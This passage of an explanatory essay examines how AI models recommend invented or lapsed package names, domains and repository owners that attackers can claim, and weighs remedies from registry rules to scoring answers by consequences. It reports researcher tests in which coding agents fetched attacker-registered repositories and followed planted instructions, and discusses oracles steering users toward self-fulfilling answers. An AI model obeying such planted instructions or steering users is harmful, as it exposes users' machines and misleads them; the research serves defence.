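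Models sometimes recommend packages that no longer exist. The names Churilov collected from five models included 15 npm names whose packages had been withdrawn, 14 of them before the models answered. That is far fewer than the 2,282 invented names in the same data, but the method cannot find names that had lapsed and been taken over by an attacker, because it counts a name as valid if any package existed under it when the model answered.

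AI models themselves have names that others can later claim. On Hugging Face, a model's full name is an account name and a model name separated by a slash. Unit 42 showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that when an author deleted an account, someone else could register the account name and upload a different model under the old full name.

A name could also be taken over after a legitimate transfer. When an author moved a model to a new account, Hugging Face forwarded requests from the old name to the new one. If the author later deleted the old account, whoever registered its name next received those requests instead.

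Google and Microsoft offered Hugging Face models in their own cloud catalogues. Unit 42 took over the names of deleted accounts that the catalogues still listed, and got its own code to run on the servers the catalogues set up for the models. Google now scans daily for models whose authors are no longer on Hugging Face. Unit 42 also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to models by names a stranger could take. A coding assistant that learned from those repositories would repeat the names accurately.

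npm had a related weakness until October 2026. Its Trusted Publishing feature lets developers upload releases automatically from a repository on the code-hosting platform GitHub, without storing a password. npm identified the trusted repository by its name, although GitHub also gives every repository a permanent ID. According to Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, the security company Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. Until then a package could keep its name and its owner and still deliver a stranger's code, because a different name behind it had changed hands.

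Bloom also estimated that AI agents, programs in which a model carries out commands as well as writing text, install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to about 350 on a developer's machine. Bloom reported blocking one customer's agent as it tried to install an affected package. The figures come from a security vendor's own customers, but they suggest that fewer people now look at a package name before the install command runs.

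Some names are valid inside a company but unclaimed outside it. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that install software may fetch a public package in place of a company's private one if the two have the same name. Churilov treats this as a forerunner of slopsquatting. It can happen without any error by the model, since an assistant that has learned a company's own code may give the private name correctly. The employee's settings then determine which registry the install command checks first.

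### Cloud storage and phone numbers

Companies often distribute software from *buckets*, named storage spaces rented from a cloud provider. Amazon's bucket names were unique across all its customers, and when a customer deleted a bucket, any other customer could reuse its name. Programs and installation scripts that contained the old address then requested their files from the new customer's bucket.

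The security company watchTowr tested this for *8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look Amateur* (2025). It found about 150 abandoned buckets that companies, governments and software projects had once used, and registered them for a little over $400. In two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests, including requests for software updates and complete virtual machine images. Some came from government and military networks. Amazon responded by blocking those names, but watchTowr argued that Amazon should stop reissuing any used name.

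There are fewer potential victims than the eight million requests suggest, since one forgotten program can request the same file every minute. The former holders share the blame, because an empty bucket costs almost nothing to keep. But a company that discontinues a product has little reason to think about the people still running it, and no reason to think about what a model may have learned from the product's manual.

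Phone companies have to reuse numbers because the supply is limited. In the United States, they must leave a disconnected number unused for at least 45 days. *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers in the United States* (Lee and Narayanan, 2021) sampled 259 numbers that two large carriers were offering to new customers. Of these, 171 were still tied to accounts at popular websites, and 100 were tied to login details that had leaked online. Lee and Narayanan also held 200 recycled numbers for a week, and 19 received sensitive calls or messages meant for the previous holder, such as login codes.

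That study measured the danger to the previous holder. A model that gives out an old number puts the caller at risk instead, because they may tell a stranger things meant for a bank or a clinic. The best-documented case of an AI answer giving a fraudulent number is of a different kind. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a man looking for a cruise line's customer service called a number from Google's AI-written search summary. He reached a scammer, gave his credit card details and later found charges he did not recognise.

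Nothing suggests that this number had ever belonged to the cruise line, so a ban on reusing phone numbers, even if it were possible, would not have protected this caller. Scammers put their own numbers next to company names on web pages, and a summary that draws on those pages repeats them. The naming system contributes to the harm because customers have no public register of who holds each number. With web domains, a careful user can compare the address with one on a bank card or an old statement.

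### Installation instructions for AI agents

Some companies now write documentation specifically for AI agents, usually in a file called llms.txt, a convention that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed in September 2024. The file describes a website in plain text and lists the pages that a model should read. Software companies often include installation instructions in theirs. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 such files, and a plugin produced two thirds of them.

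In August 2026 the security researcher Alon Hertz reported that some of these instructions named packages and domains that nobody held. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026) says he started from about 15,000 companies and collected 8,565 files from 6,214 working domains. The files contained more than 237 package names, domains and subdomains that a stranger could have claimed. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the packages belonged to six registries, including PyPI and npm. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives a slightly lower count of files and says the unclaimed references appeared on 120 sites, about 2% of those examined.

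Hertz registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when they ran. The first report arrived within four minutes, from what he identified as a Fortune 500 company's network. Another such company followed within the hour, and TechRadar mentions a few dozen more after that.

A report of this kind shows that the package ran somewhere on a company's network, but an automated security scanner could have run it, so Hertz had better evidence from a direct test of two command-line agents and five configurations of leading models. In some runs, the agent was given only a task and a vendor's name, and it looked up the vendor's documentation on its own and installed a package that the vendor had never registered.

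An attacker had already exploited one such gap. The documentation of Clerk, which provides login services, referred to a tool by its command name, and the attacker had registered an npm package under that name. The package sent details of the user's computer to an outside server. Clerk has since corrected the instructions, which, as 三村 explains, now name Clerk's own package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, as the source of the command.

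In these cases the official documentation itself contained the dangerous name, which is the most useful finding for people who blame the naming systems. Giving a model up-to-date official documentation is the usual way to stop it inventing names, but a model that copied this documentation exactly would still have misled the user. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) criticises the llms.txt specification for having no provision for signing or integrity checks. Cryptographic signatures would not have helped much here, because they would only have confirmed that the company wrote the file, which it did.

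It is less clear where the names came from. TechRadar lists human error, renamed packages, copying mistakes and "hallucinated documentation" among the possible causes. If a company used a model to write its llms.txt file, the problem may have started with a name the model made up.

Few of these files are read, either. In a sample from the marketing-software company Ahrefs, 97% of llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026. But among the AI tools that did fetch them, Claude Code came second, and it is a coding agent, the kind of tool that acts on install commands.

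### Banning reuse

The simplest remedy for lapsed names is never to give them to anyone else. JFrog asked PyPI to adopt this rule. According to Computer Weekly, PyPI had by then been considering such a rule for more than two years without deciding, although it warns owners who delete a project that the name will become available to others. PEP 763, a later proposal to restrict deletion, lapsed in 2025.

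A ban on reusing names causes few problems where names are plentiful. The 22,000 names that JFrog counted equal less than 3% of the 857,000 now registered on PyPI, and an honest developer can choose another. A ban is harder for domains because short, memorable ones are scarce. A registry that retired each of them after one use would slowly run out, and phone companies could not retire used numbers at all.

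Where banning the reuse of names is impractical, naming systems usually impose a waiting period instead, but the existing periods are much too short for models. They give a former holder time to notice a missed payment, or callers time to learn a new number. A model may learn a name from a page that is already two years old, be released some months later and stay in use for another year. If a domain lapses the day after training, someone else can own it within 80 days, before many models are released.

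A ban also does nothing when a project changes hands without being deleted. An owner can sell the project or hand it to a new maintainer, or a thief can get into the account, as happened with ctx. A ban can block honest users too. The maintainers of codecov would have needed an exception to get their own name back, and a registry that makes exceptions for former owners must be able to recognise them.

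### Prohibited names and security holds

Registries can also block names that nobody has ever held, as PyPI does with its list of prohibited names. On npm, a name can begin with a *scope*, such as `@ember`, and only the organisation that owns the scope can publish packages under it. npm can also put a *security hold* on a malicious package's name by replacing the package with a harmless placeholder.

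Churilov provides the only good test of how much these rules catch. In April 2026 he sent PyPI's security staff and the security company Socket a list of names that all five of his models had invented, and asked which of them an outsider could register.

| Registry | Names on the list | Closed to outsiders | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| PyPI | 109 as first reported, 121 in the stored data | 68 or 80 | 41 |

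Of the six closed npm names, four belonged to the Ember organisation's scope, one already had a package and one was under a security hold. PyPI's staff did not say which 41 names were open. Across both registries, 53 names were open, or about 40% of the list, so a count of invented names is more than twice the number an attacker could use. This share may not hold for names that are invented less often. Churilov has since corrected the list, removing about a quarter of the PyPI names, but has not re-estimated the share.

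Security holds work well once they are in place. Thirteen of the npm names that the models suggested were already under a hold at the time, so a programmer who followed the advice got a harmless package, though not the one meant. But npm can only put a hold on a name after it learns that the package was malicious, and by then somebody may have installed it.

Scopes can also fail, because a model can invent the scope itself, and a stranger can then claim it much as they would a package name. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes this practice on ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for AI agents. PyPI has no scopes, and a model's 88 most widely shared invented package names on that registry are plain names.

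### Whether registries could reserve enough names

Critics object that plausible names are practically unlimited, so no registry can reserve them all. Spracklen and colleagues collected 205,474 different invented names from 16 models, and 81% of those names were produced by only one of the models. Later models will invent others.

But a registry could prevent much of the harm without reserving every name, because models invent some names much more often than others. In Churilov's corrected data, the five models gave invented names 6,363 times. The 104 names that all five invented make up less than 5% of the different names but 2,699 of those mentions, or 42%. Anyone who can run the same test could give a registry such a list, and Churilov estimates that his cost about $1,160.

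The 42% applies only to the questions in that test. Programmers who ask about other subjects would get other invented names. Attackers would also move on to names that the registry had not reserved, which would be less profitable but still free to register. Reserving the common names therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. The registry would also have to keep testing new models for as long as people use them.

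A general rule might save some of that work. More than half of the 104 names differ from a registered package's name by one added, removed or replaced character. If registries refused all such names, they would block many invented names and most misspellings.

Such rules would also turn away many honest developers. Changing one letter of a six-letter name can produce 150 other names, and PyPI and npm together hold about five million names. Widening the rule to two edits would make it almost meaningless. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names were within two edits of an existing package, and concluded that such a match "says little".

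### Defensive registration

Companies and researchers can protect a name by registering it before an attacker does. Lanyado did this with huggingface-cli, and JFrog did it with the deleted PyPI names. This approach works immediately and requires no change to a registry's rules.

The protection lasts only as long as the defender keeps the name. Package names are free to hold, but PyPI's staff may remove an empty package as name squatting, which would make the name available again. Domains must be renewed every year. In *Phantom squatting*, Kaleli and Starov (2026) counted about 250,000 unregistered phantom domains for Unit 42. At an ordinary price of around $10 each, holding them all would cost about $2.5 million a year. If the defender stopped paying, they would all go back on sale, some with more visitors than before.

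Defensive registration also requires users to trust the defender. Users of a deleted package cannot know whether the new holder means well, and an install program could not have distinguished JFrog's empty packages from an attacker's first upload. A registry can avoid this problem by holding the name itself, as npm does with its placeholders, and only the registry can promise never to sell the name.

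### Identifiers that nobody can take over

A more thorough remedy is to stop relying on names to guarantee what a file contains. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a hash of the standard kind. A developer can record the hash of each package in a *lock file*, and the install software then rejects any package that doesn't match, even if someone else has taken over its name.

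Hashes would also end slopsquatting, at least where people used them instead of names. If a model makes up a hash, no file matches it, and an attacker cannot create one that does.

Few people could use hashes in this way, however. A standard hash has 64 characters, and a model would have to reproduce every one for every release of every package. In practice, someone looks up a name first and records the hash of whatever it leads to. If an attacker already owns the name by then, the lock file will pin the attacker's package.

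Fixed contents have other drawbacks. A developer who installs the same file every time misses the repairs in later releases. On PyPI, nobody can replace an uploaded distribution file, even if the project's name passes to another user, which protects users of lock files from substitution. But according to CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency response team, a lock file can still fetch a malicious package after PyPI has removed it. For training images, Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset compilers publish hashes along with the addresses. They found that this would reject many harmless images too, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures.

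Permanent account or repository IDs are a compromise. An ID stays with the same account or repository when the name changes and is never reassigned, while the contents can still change. GitHub's fix for Trusted Publishing relies on such IDs. They would also have prevented the takeovers of Hugging Face names if the catalogues had stored an ID for each author. An ID does not show whether its holder is honest, and it does not protect against a stolen account. As with a hash, someone must also look up the ID while the name still points to the right account or repository.

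### The value of open registration

The remaining objection is that open registration is worth its risks. Most of PyPI's 857,000 names exist because people can publish there without paying or asking permission. If PyPI's staff had to approve each new project, they would need to judge the purpose of software that nobody has used yet. Students and volunteers would wait longest, since they have no company to vouch for them.

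A registration fee would be easier to run, but evidence from other naming systems suggests that a small one would not deter attackers. Domains and storage buckets already cost money, yet an attacker could have controlled 40,000 training images for $60, and watchTowr paid about $3 for each of its buckets. A fee high enough to deter someone who expects to steal passwords from a large company would exclude most people who write free software.

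These arguments support the right to claim a used name much less than the right to claim a new one. A newcomer who cannot have a deleted package's name loses a little convenience and perhaps some visitors who were looking for something else, whereas the old package's users may lose control of their computers if someone else claims the name. The case against the naming systems is therefore much stronger for reassigned identifiers than for invented names, which anyone must be able to claim if registration is to stay open.

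Even for reassigned identifiers, no single authority can make the change. The cases above involve PyPI, npm, four other package registries, Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon, the domain registries and the phone companies. Most of the operators that acted did so only after a researcher showed them a particular gap, and some closed only that gap. A model recommends names from all of them, and its users have no simple way to tell which operators still let strangers claim old names.

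## The view that answers should be scored by what they lead others to do

People who blame the models and people who blame the naming systems both want an answer to be true and to stay true until someone uses it. Others question that goal because, if an answer gives a stranger a reason to change the facts, scoring for truth can reward answers that get users hurt. They think the score should count what happens after the model answers.

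No author seems to have argued this view in full for package names or web addresses. Its parts come from research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, on AI systems that only answer questions, and on the economics of online crime.

### Why truth may be the wrong target

For most questions, truth is a good stand-in for usefulness because the answer does not change the facts. A mountain's height stays the same when a model gets it wrong. But when a model invents a package name, an attacker can register it, and the package then exists.

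Some wrong answers can also be much more dangerous than others that earn the same score. If 100 programmers get 100 different invented names, each of them probably sees an error message. If they all get the same name, an attacker can reach all 100 by registering it.

Even a correct answer can make a package a target for attack. Suppose a model starts recommending a good but little-known package, and thousands of people install it. The maintainer's account is now worth stealing. If the maintainer's email domain has lapsed, as in the ctx case, a thief may be able to take over the account for the price of the domain. The model's answer would still pass a test of whether it was true on the day it was given.

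Warnings have the opposite problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask an AI system to identify future risks, they want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If a model warns that strangers could claim a name and the registry reserves it in response, the warning becomes false because it worked, and a truth score taken a month later would count it as a mistake.

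*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a close parallel in medicine. A doctor may withhold a demanding treatment from patients a model predicts will do badly. Those patients then do badly, which makes the model look accurate.

### Predictions that change their outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a general mathematical form. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

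Ordinary machine learning looks for the model settings $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as $D(\theta)$. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that appears once people use it:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the loss on case $Z$. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it brings about itself:

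$$\theta_{stable} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{stable})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

We can check for stability by comparing models on the same data, but checking for optimality requires working out how the world would have responded to each model.

The two can differ even for a coin. Suppose a forecast of $0.5 + \theta$ gives the coin a $0.7 + 0.2\theta$ chance of landing heads. This is a special case of an example in the paper. Suppose also that the loss is squared error.

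- The stable forecast is 75%. The coin then lands heads 75% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.1875.
- The optimal forecast is 83%. The coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but the expected loss is lower, at 0.1833.

The optimal forecast is an exaggeration, which pays because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

A developer who keeps retraining on the latest data will arrive at a stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data doesn't change too much when the model does. The optimal model is usually much harder to find because, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, one has to explore how the world would respond to every possible model.

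A low loss does not make a prediction useful, either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape events and whose forecasts no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It then discusses whether such predictors are valuable.

To score answers by what they lead others to do, a developer could choose a loss that measures harm to users instead of accuracy, then look for the model that minimizes it. Retraining alone teaches a model to avoid names that attackers already hold, but the optimal model would also avoid giving attackers a reason to claim new ones.

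### Scoring rules when the forecast moves the event

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied forecasts that do. In their model, an expert reports a probability $p$, and the report changes the true probability to $f(p)$. They count a report as honest if it is a *fixed point*, where $p = f(p)$, so that it is still accurate after people have read it.

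They prove four main results:

- For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest report in which a dishonest report scores better.
- Under fairly mild conditions, this is the normal case. Unless the best-scoring report gives some outcome a probability of zero, it is almost never honest.
- For events with two outcomes, one can design a rule that makes the error as small as one likes, if one knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But such a rule must punish errors at some probabilities exponentially more than at others, which makes it impractical.
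- For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

The last result applies to a model that forecasts who will hold a package name, because there are at least three possible outcomes: nobody holds it, the intended project holds it, or an attacker does.

If each extra point in a two-outcome forecast moves the true chance by a fifth of a point, the forecast with the best Brier score can be up to 10 points off. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities.

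Even a requirement to be honest may not determine which forecast to give, because several honest forecasts may exist. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score does not favor a forecast that probably saves the bank over one that probably ruins it.

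The formal idea closest to the third view is the *utility score*, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) analyse in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The forecaster describes what would happen under each possible action, the user takes the action that looks best, and the forecaster's score equals the user's benefit. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to help the user choose well.

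However, a false forecast scores as well as a true one if it leads to the same action. A model that falsely said a malicious package had been deleted would score as well as one that called it malicious. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for accuracy that is too small to outweigh the benefit of a better action. Setting the bonus requires knowing the smallest difference in benefit between any two actions.

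Their paper also offers some support for keeping truth as the target. A forecast of Covid-19 cases may turn out wrong because it prompts a lockdown, but a pair of forecasts, one with a lockdown and one without, can both be right. Similarly, "N is the weather library if this account published it" stays true even if a stranger takes over N, though the user then has to check who published the package. However, Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still reward false conditional forecasts, because a forecaster may gain by steering the user towards the action whose outcome is easiest to predict.

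### The attacker's threshold

An attacker's response is easier to model than that of a bank's customers, because it depends mostly on profit. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that a financially motivated attacker needs an average gain greater than the cost, where the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. For a package name, this becomes

$$q \cdot N \cdot v > c$$

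where $q$ is the share of answers that give the name, $N$ is the number of queries, $v$ is the gain per victim, and $c$ is the cost of taking and using the name. The formula assumes that everyone who gets the name installs it.

With 10,000 queries, a gain of $0.50 per victim and a cost of $10, the attacker breaks even at 20 victims, so any unclaimed name that appears in more than 0.2% of answers is profitable to claim.

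These values are illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on them. Herley cites an underground market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines, or 10 to 18 cents each, which would raise the threshold to between 0.6% and 1%. Those prices are old and refer to ordinary home computers. A developer's machine may hold the keys to a company's servers. If that machine is worth $50 to the attacker, a single victim covers the cost.

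The number of queries matters just as much. The 605 names that Claude Haiku 4.5 invented in Churilov's test came up 1,098 times in about 40,000 answers, so the average name appeared in about 0.005% of answers, far below the 0.2% threshold. With the same figures of $0.50 and $10, an average name would become worth registering at about 440,000 queries, which is not many for a popular coding assistant. Since registration is free, most of the $10 would have to be the value of the attacker's time.

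Now compare three models that each answer the 10,000 queries. All their other answers are correct, and the attacker tests each model in advance.

| Model | Invented names | Accuracy | Attacker's income per name | Users attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One name, given 100 times | 99.0% | $50 | 100 |
| B | 100 names, given once each | 99.0% | $0.50 | 0 |
| C | One name, given 50 times | 99.5% | $25 | 50 |

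Scoring by truth ranks C first and ties A with B, while scoring by the number of users attacked ranks B first, even though B is wrong twice as often as C.

The threshold also affects whether a model should answer at all. Suppose it is 90% sure that N is the right package, and that otherwise nobody holds N. A right name is worth 1 point to the user, an error message costs 0.1 points, an attacker's package costs 20, and abstaining scores 0. If few users will get this answer, no attacker bothers with N, and the expected value of giving the name is

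$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.89.$$

If the model will give the same answer to thousands of users, an attacker takes N whenever it is free, and the value becomes

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1.$$

The model should then abstain. In the grading scheme of Kalai and colleagues, this means a confidence threshold of about 9% for a rare answer and 95% for a common one. The right threshold depends on how many other users get the same name, so a test that grades each answer separately cannot set it.

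Domain registration provides a real example of such a threshold, though it didn't involve attacks. Buyers could once return a new domain within five days for a full refund, and speculators used this to try out domains in bulk. ICANN, which coordinates the domain system, reports in *The End of Domain Tasting* that buyers returned 17.7 million domains in June 2008. In July, ICANN began charging $0.20 for each return above a monthly allowance, and returns fell to 2.8 million. By April 2009, when most registries charged at least $6.75, they had fallen to 58,218.

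Most of those trial registrations must have been worth less than 20 cents each to the speculators. A small fee can therefore stop people from claiming names by the million, but not an attacker who wants only a few.

### The need for a model of the attacker

Critics can object that nobody knows $v$ and $c$, and that the ranking of the three models depends on them. Model B came first because each of its 100 names would cost the attacker $10. But an attacker who has written one malicious package can upload it under 100 names for almost nothing. The names would then bring in $50 for little more than $10 in total, and B would be as dangerous as A. Herley calls attacks *scalable* if their cost grows much more slowly than the number of victims, and slopsquatting could well be scalable. A developer who trained a model to spread its inventions over many names would be relying on a guess about the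 attacker's costs and income.

The standard theory of performative prediction offers limited help. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who can simulate how the world responds can train a nearly optimal model without deploying it. Otherwise, the developer has to learn from what happens after release, which here means waiting for attackers to find victims.

Convergence is also in doubt. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes people respond smoothly, whereas other models of strategic behaviour start from what each person wants. An attacker's response can be abrupt. In the example above, an attacker takes a name that appears in 21 answers but not one that appears in 19.

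Retraining could then fix the problem only temporarily. Once an attacker buys a phantom domain, the developer trains the model to stop giving it. The attacker loses the visitors and lets the domain lapse. The domain then looks harmless in the next round of data, and the model may go back to giving it.

A rough model of the attacker may still be enough. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) assumes that an adversary maximises expected gain, and uses probabilities to represent the forecaster's uncertainty about the adversary's beliefs and preferences. Suppose a developer thinks a victim is equally likely to be worth $0.10 or $5 to the attacker. A name that appears in 0.3% of the 10,000 answers would bring in $3 or $150, so there is a 50% chance that it is worth taking. The average penalty for a wrong name is then about 10 points, and the AI model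 should give the name only if its confidence is at least 91%.

The objection is therefore strong against fine distinctions, such as ranking B above C. It is much weaker against penalizing wrong names more heavily when a model gives them often, because that makes sense under almost any assumption about the attacker.

### The risk of steering

A more serious worry is that a model scored by its effects on the world may learn to produce effects nobody asked for. It could reduce attacks by recommending only the largest packages, whose maintainers guard their accounts best, but then hardly anyone would discover a new project. It could also exaggerate the dangers of installing anything. Both habits would improve a score based on how many users are attacked.

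Scoring for accuracy does not remove this risk, as the exaggerated coin forecast showed. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that accuracy scores reward a system for making the world more predictable, noting that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". This could happen without developers intending it, if a model searches for the answer with the best expected score or if companies keep whichever models do well in the market.

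Most research on the problem concerns *oracles*, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that even a purely predictive system may in effect choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest rewarding an oracle only on the rare occasions when a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone and checks it later. The oracle then gains nothing from influencing its readers. They tested the idea on profit forecasts for 26 fictional companies, where a published forecast partly fulfilled itself. The oracle's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because it was predicting a world in which nobody had read them.

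This design would fail badly for names. If nobody sees an invented name, no attacker registers it, so the oracle would learn that the name leads only to an error message. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes the general criticism that the design's answers describe the wrong world as soon as somebody reads them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a list of answers that people have approved in advance. They advise against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. A request for a package name is such a question if the model may answer with a name nobody has registered. Limiting the model to a list of approved packages would rule out those names.

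Heitzig does not object to influence, since people consult an oracle to act on its answer. He sees a danger that the system may choose among several answers that would each come true. He proposes that it report a range of probabilities, fixed by a mathematical rule that leaves it no choice. This could work for a question about risk, but an install command needs a single name.

Hudson would instead have two or more systems compete, and score each by how much more accurate it is than the others. A system that makes the world easier to predict gains nothing, because its rivals benefit equally. He proves that this removes the incentive to influence the user's choice. But it removes any reward for protecting the user too, which was the reason for scoring answers by their consequences.

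Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a compromise. They would train a system only to predict, on a fixed set of data, and never reward it for the consequences of its answers. A separate program, with explicit rules that people can inspect, would query the predictor for the probability that an answer causes harm. If answering would make harm too much more likely than staying silent would, the program would withhold the answer. In the example above, the predictor would give a 90% chance that N is the right package and estimate the chance of an attack, and the program would compare the risks and withhold the name.

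This would achieve much of what proponents of the third view want without giving the model an incentive to steer anyone. It is still a design with a list of requirements, and the proof of safety does not cover mistakes caused by too little data. If the training data contained little about slopsquatting, the predictor might miss the danger.

The rule against rewarding consequences is also strict enough to forbid developers from choosing between versions of a model based on what happened after people used them. A company could not try two versions on real users and keep the one that led to fewer infections, although that is the most direct way to score answers by what they lead others to do.

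## Whether attackers act on the names models invent

Researchers have shown several times that an attacker could exploit names that models invent. Real attacks are much harder to find, and no published case proves that the attacker got the name from a model. A malicious package shows only that somebody uploaded it, not where they got the name. To show that models gave attackers the idea, researchers would need to check whether attackers register names that models invent more often than equally plausible names that models don't produce.

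### How predictable the names are

An attacker gains little from registering a name that a model invents only once, so the names worth registering are those it repeats. To measure how often invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. They found that 43% of the names reappeared in every run, 39% never reappeared, and the remaining 18% reappeared in some runs.

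Different models also invent some of the same names. Churilov compared five models in pairs by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of names both models invented divided by the number at least one of them invented, and found an average of 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the most in common, sharing 344 of 1,005 names. The two Anthropic models scored only 0.18, so models do not need a common developer to invent the same names. All five models invented the same 104 names, which would be very unlikely if each picked at random from the millions of plausible ones.

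Both studies make the names look more predictable than they would be in practice. Spracklen and colleagues repeated each prompt word for word, and Churilov gave all five models the same questions, but programmers have different tasks and describe them in their own words. Across Churilov's roughly 40,000 different questions, even the 104 shared names came up only about five times each per model. An attacker would reach many people with one of these names only if the assistant or the question were very popular.

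### Repositories and add-ons for AI agents

Some other kinds of names are far more predictable. A GitHub repository's full name combines the owner's account name and the project's name, and people often remember only the project's. If a user asks a coding assistant to download a project by the project's name alone, the model has to supply the owner's.

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models name the wrong owner. They call it *HalluSquatting* when an attacker registers such a name. They also tested *skills*, add-ons that give an AI agent new instructions and code, on the ClawHub registry.

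| Test | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the owner of 10 projects from 2025 (six models) | 6,000 | 92.4% wrong |
| Name the owner of 5 projects from 2013–18 (same models) | 3,000 | 0.9% wrong |
| Install 14 skills (one model) | 140 | 127 led to a name nobody held |
| Install one popular skill (four models) | 40 | 38 led to the same name, which nobody held |

The old projects appeared in the models' training text, but the models had to guess the owners of most of the new ones. In 27% of the 6,000 queries about new projects, the model named a nonexistent account that anyone could have registered. An attacker could not register a wrongly named account that already belonged to somebody else. In 26 of the 60 project-model combinations, a single name made up more than half of the answers.

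All ten new projects were on GitHub's trending list, so many people were probably asking for them at the time. That gives an attacker a much better opportunity than a package name that appears in one answer out of thousands. The result for skills is less general, because Spira and colleagues chose 14 skills whose names had features that seemed likely to mislead an agent.

The researchers then registered one of the invented account names and put test instructions in a repository there. Each of six coding assistants fetched the repository in 7 to 20 of its 20 trials, and the planted instructions succeeded in 20% to 65% of all trials. A user's ordinary request can therefore lead to a stranger's code running on the user's machine.

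The danger depends heavily on whether the assistant searches the web first. In one set of tests, Cursor CLI got 93.4% of 939 answers right when it had searched, but only 4 of 442 when it had not. Some models searched nearly every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of runs and got the owner wrong in 71.5% of its answers about new projects. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may search more often.

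In all these tests the researchers played the attacker. Spira and colleagues show what a criminal could do but do not report any criminal doing it.

### Three package incidents

The package name react-codeshift is the clearest case of an invented name that spread by itself. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, traces it to a single upload of 47 skills written by a model. Some of the skills contained instructions for agents to run the package, which did not exist. The name seems to combine two real package names, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

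Other people copied the skills, and the name reached 237 repositories, including a Japanese translation. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found the name and registered it before anyone else did. The package then received a couple of downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the skills.

In this case there is good evidence that a model invented the name, but no attacker registered it. The name appeared in public repositories and was free to register until a defender took it. A criminal who searched systematically for unclaimed names could have found it the way Eriksen did. Either no criminals were searching, or they didn't think a few downloads a day were worth the trouble.

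Somebody did upload harmful code to npm as **unused-imports**, but the link to language models is weak. The package was part of a campaign that Koi Security reported in October 2025 and named PhantomRaven. Koi counted 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads, and wrote that the attacker chose their names to exploit the ones language models invent. As an example, it said an assistant might suggest `unused-imports` instead of the real package, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, but it did not show a model doing so.

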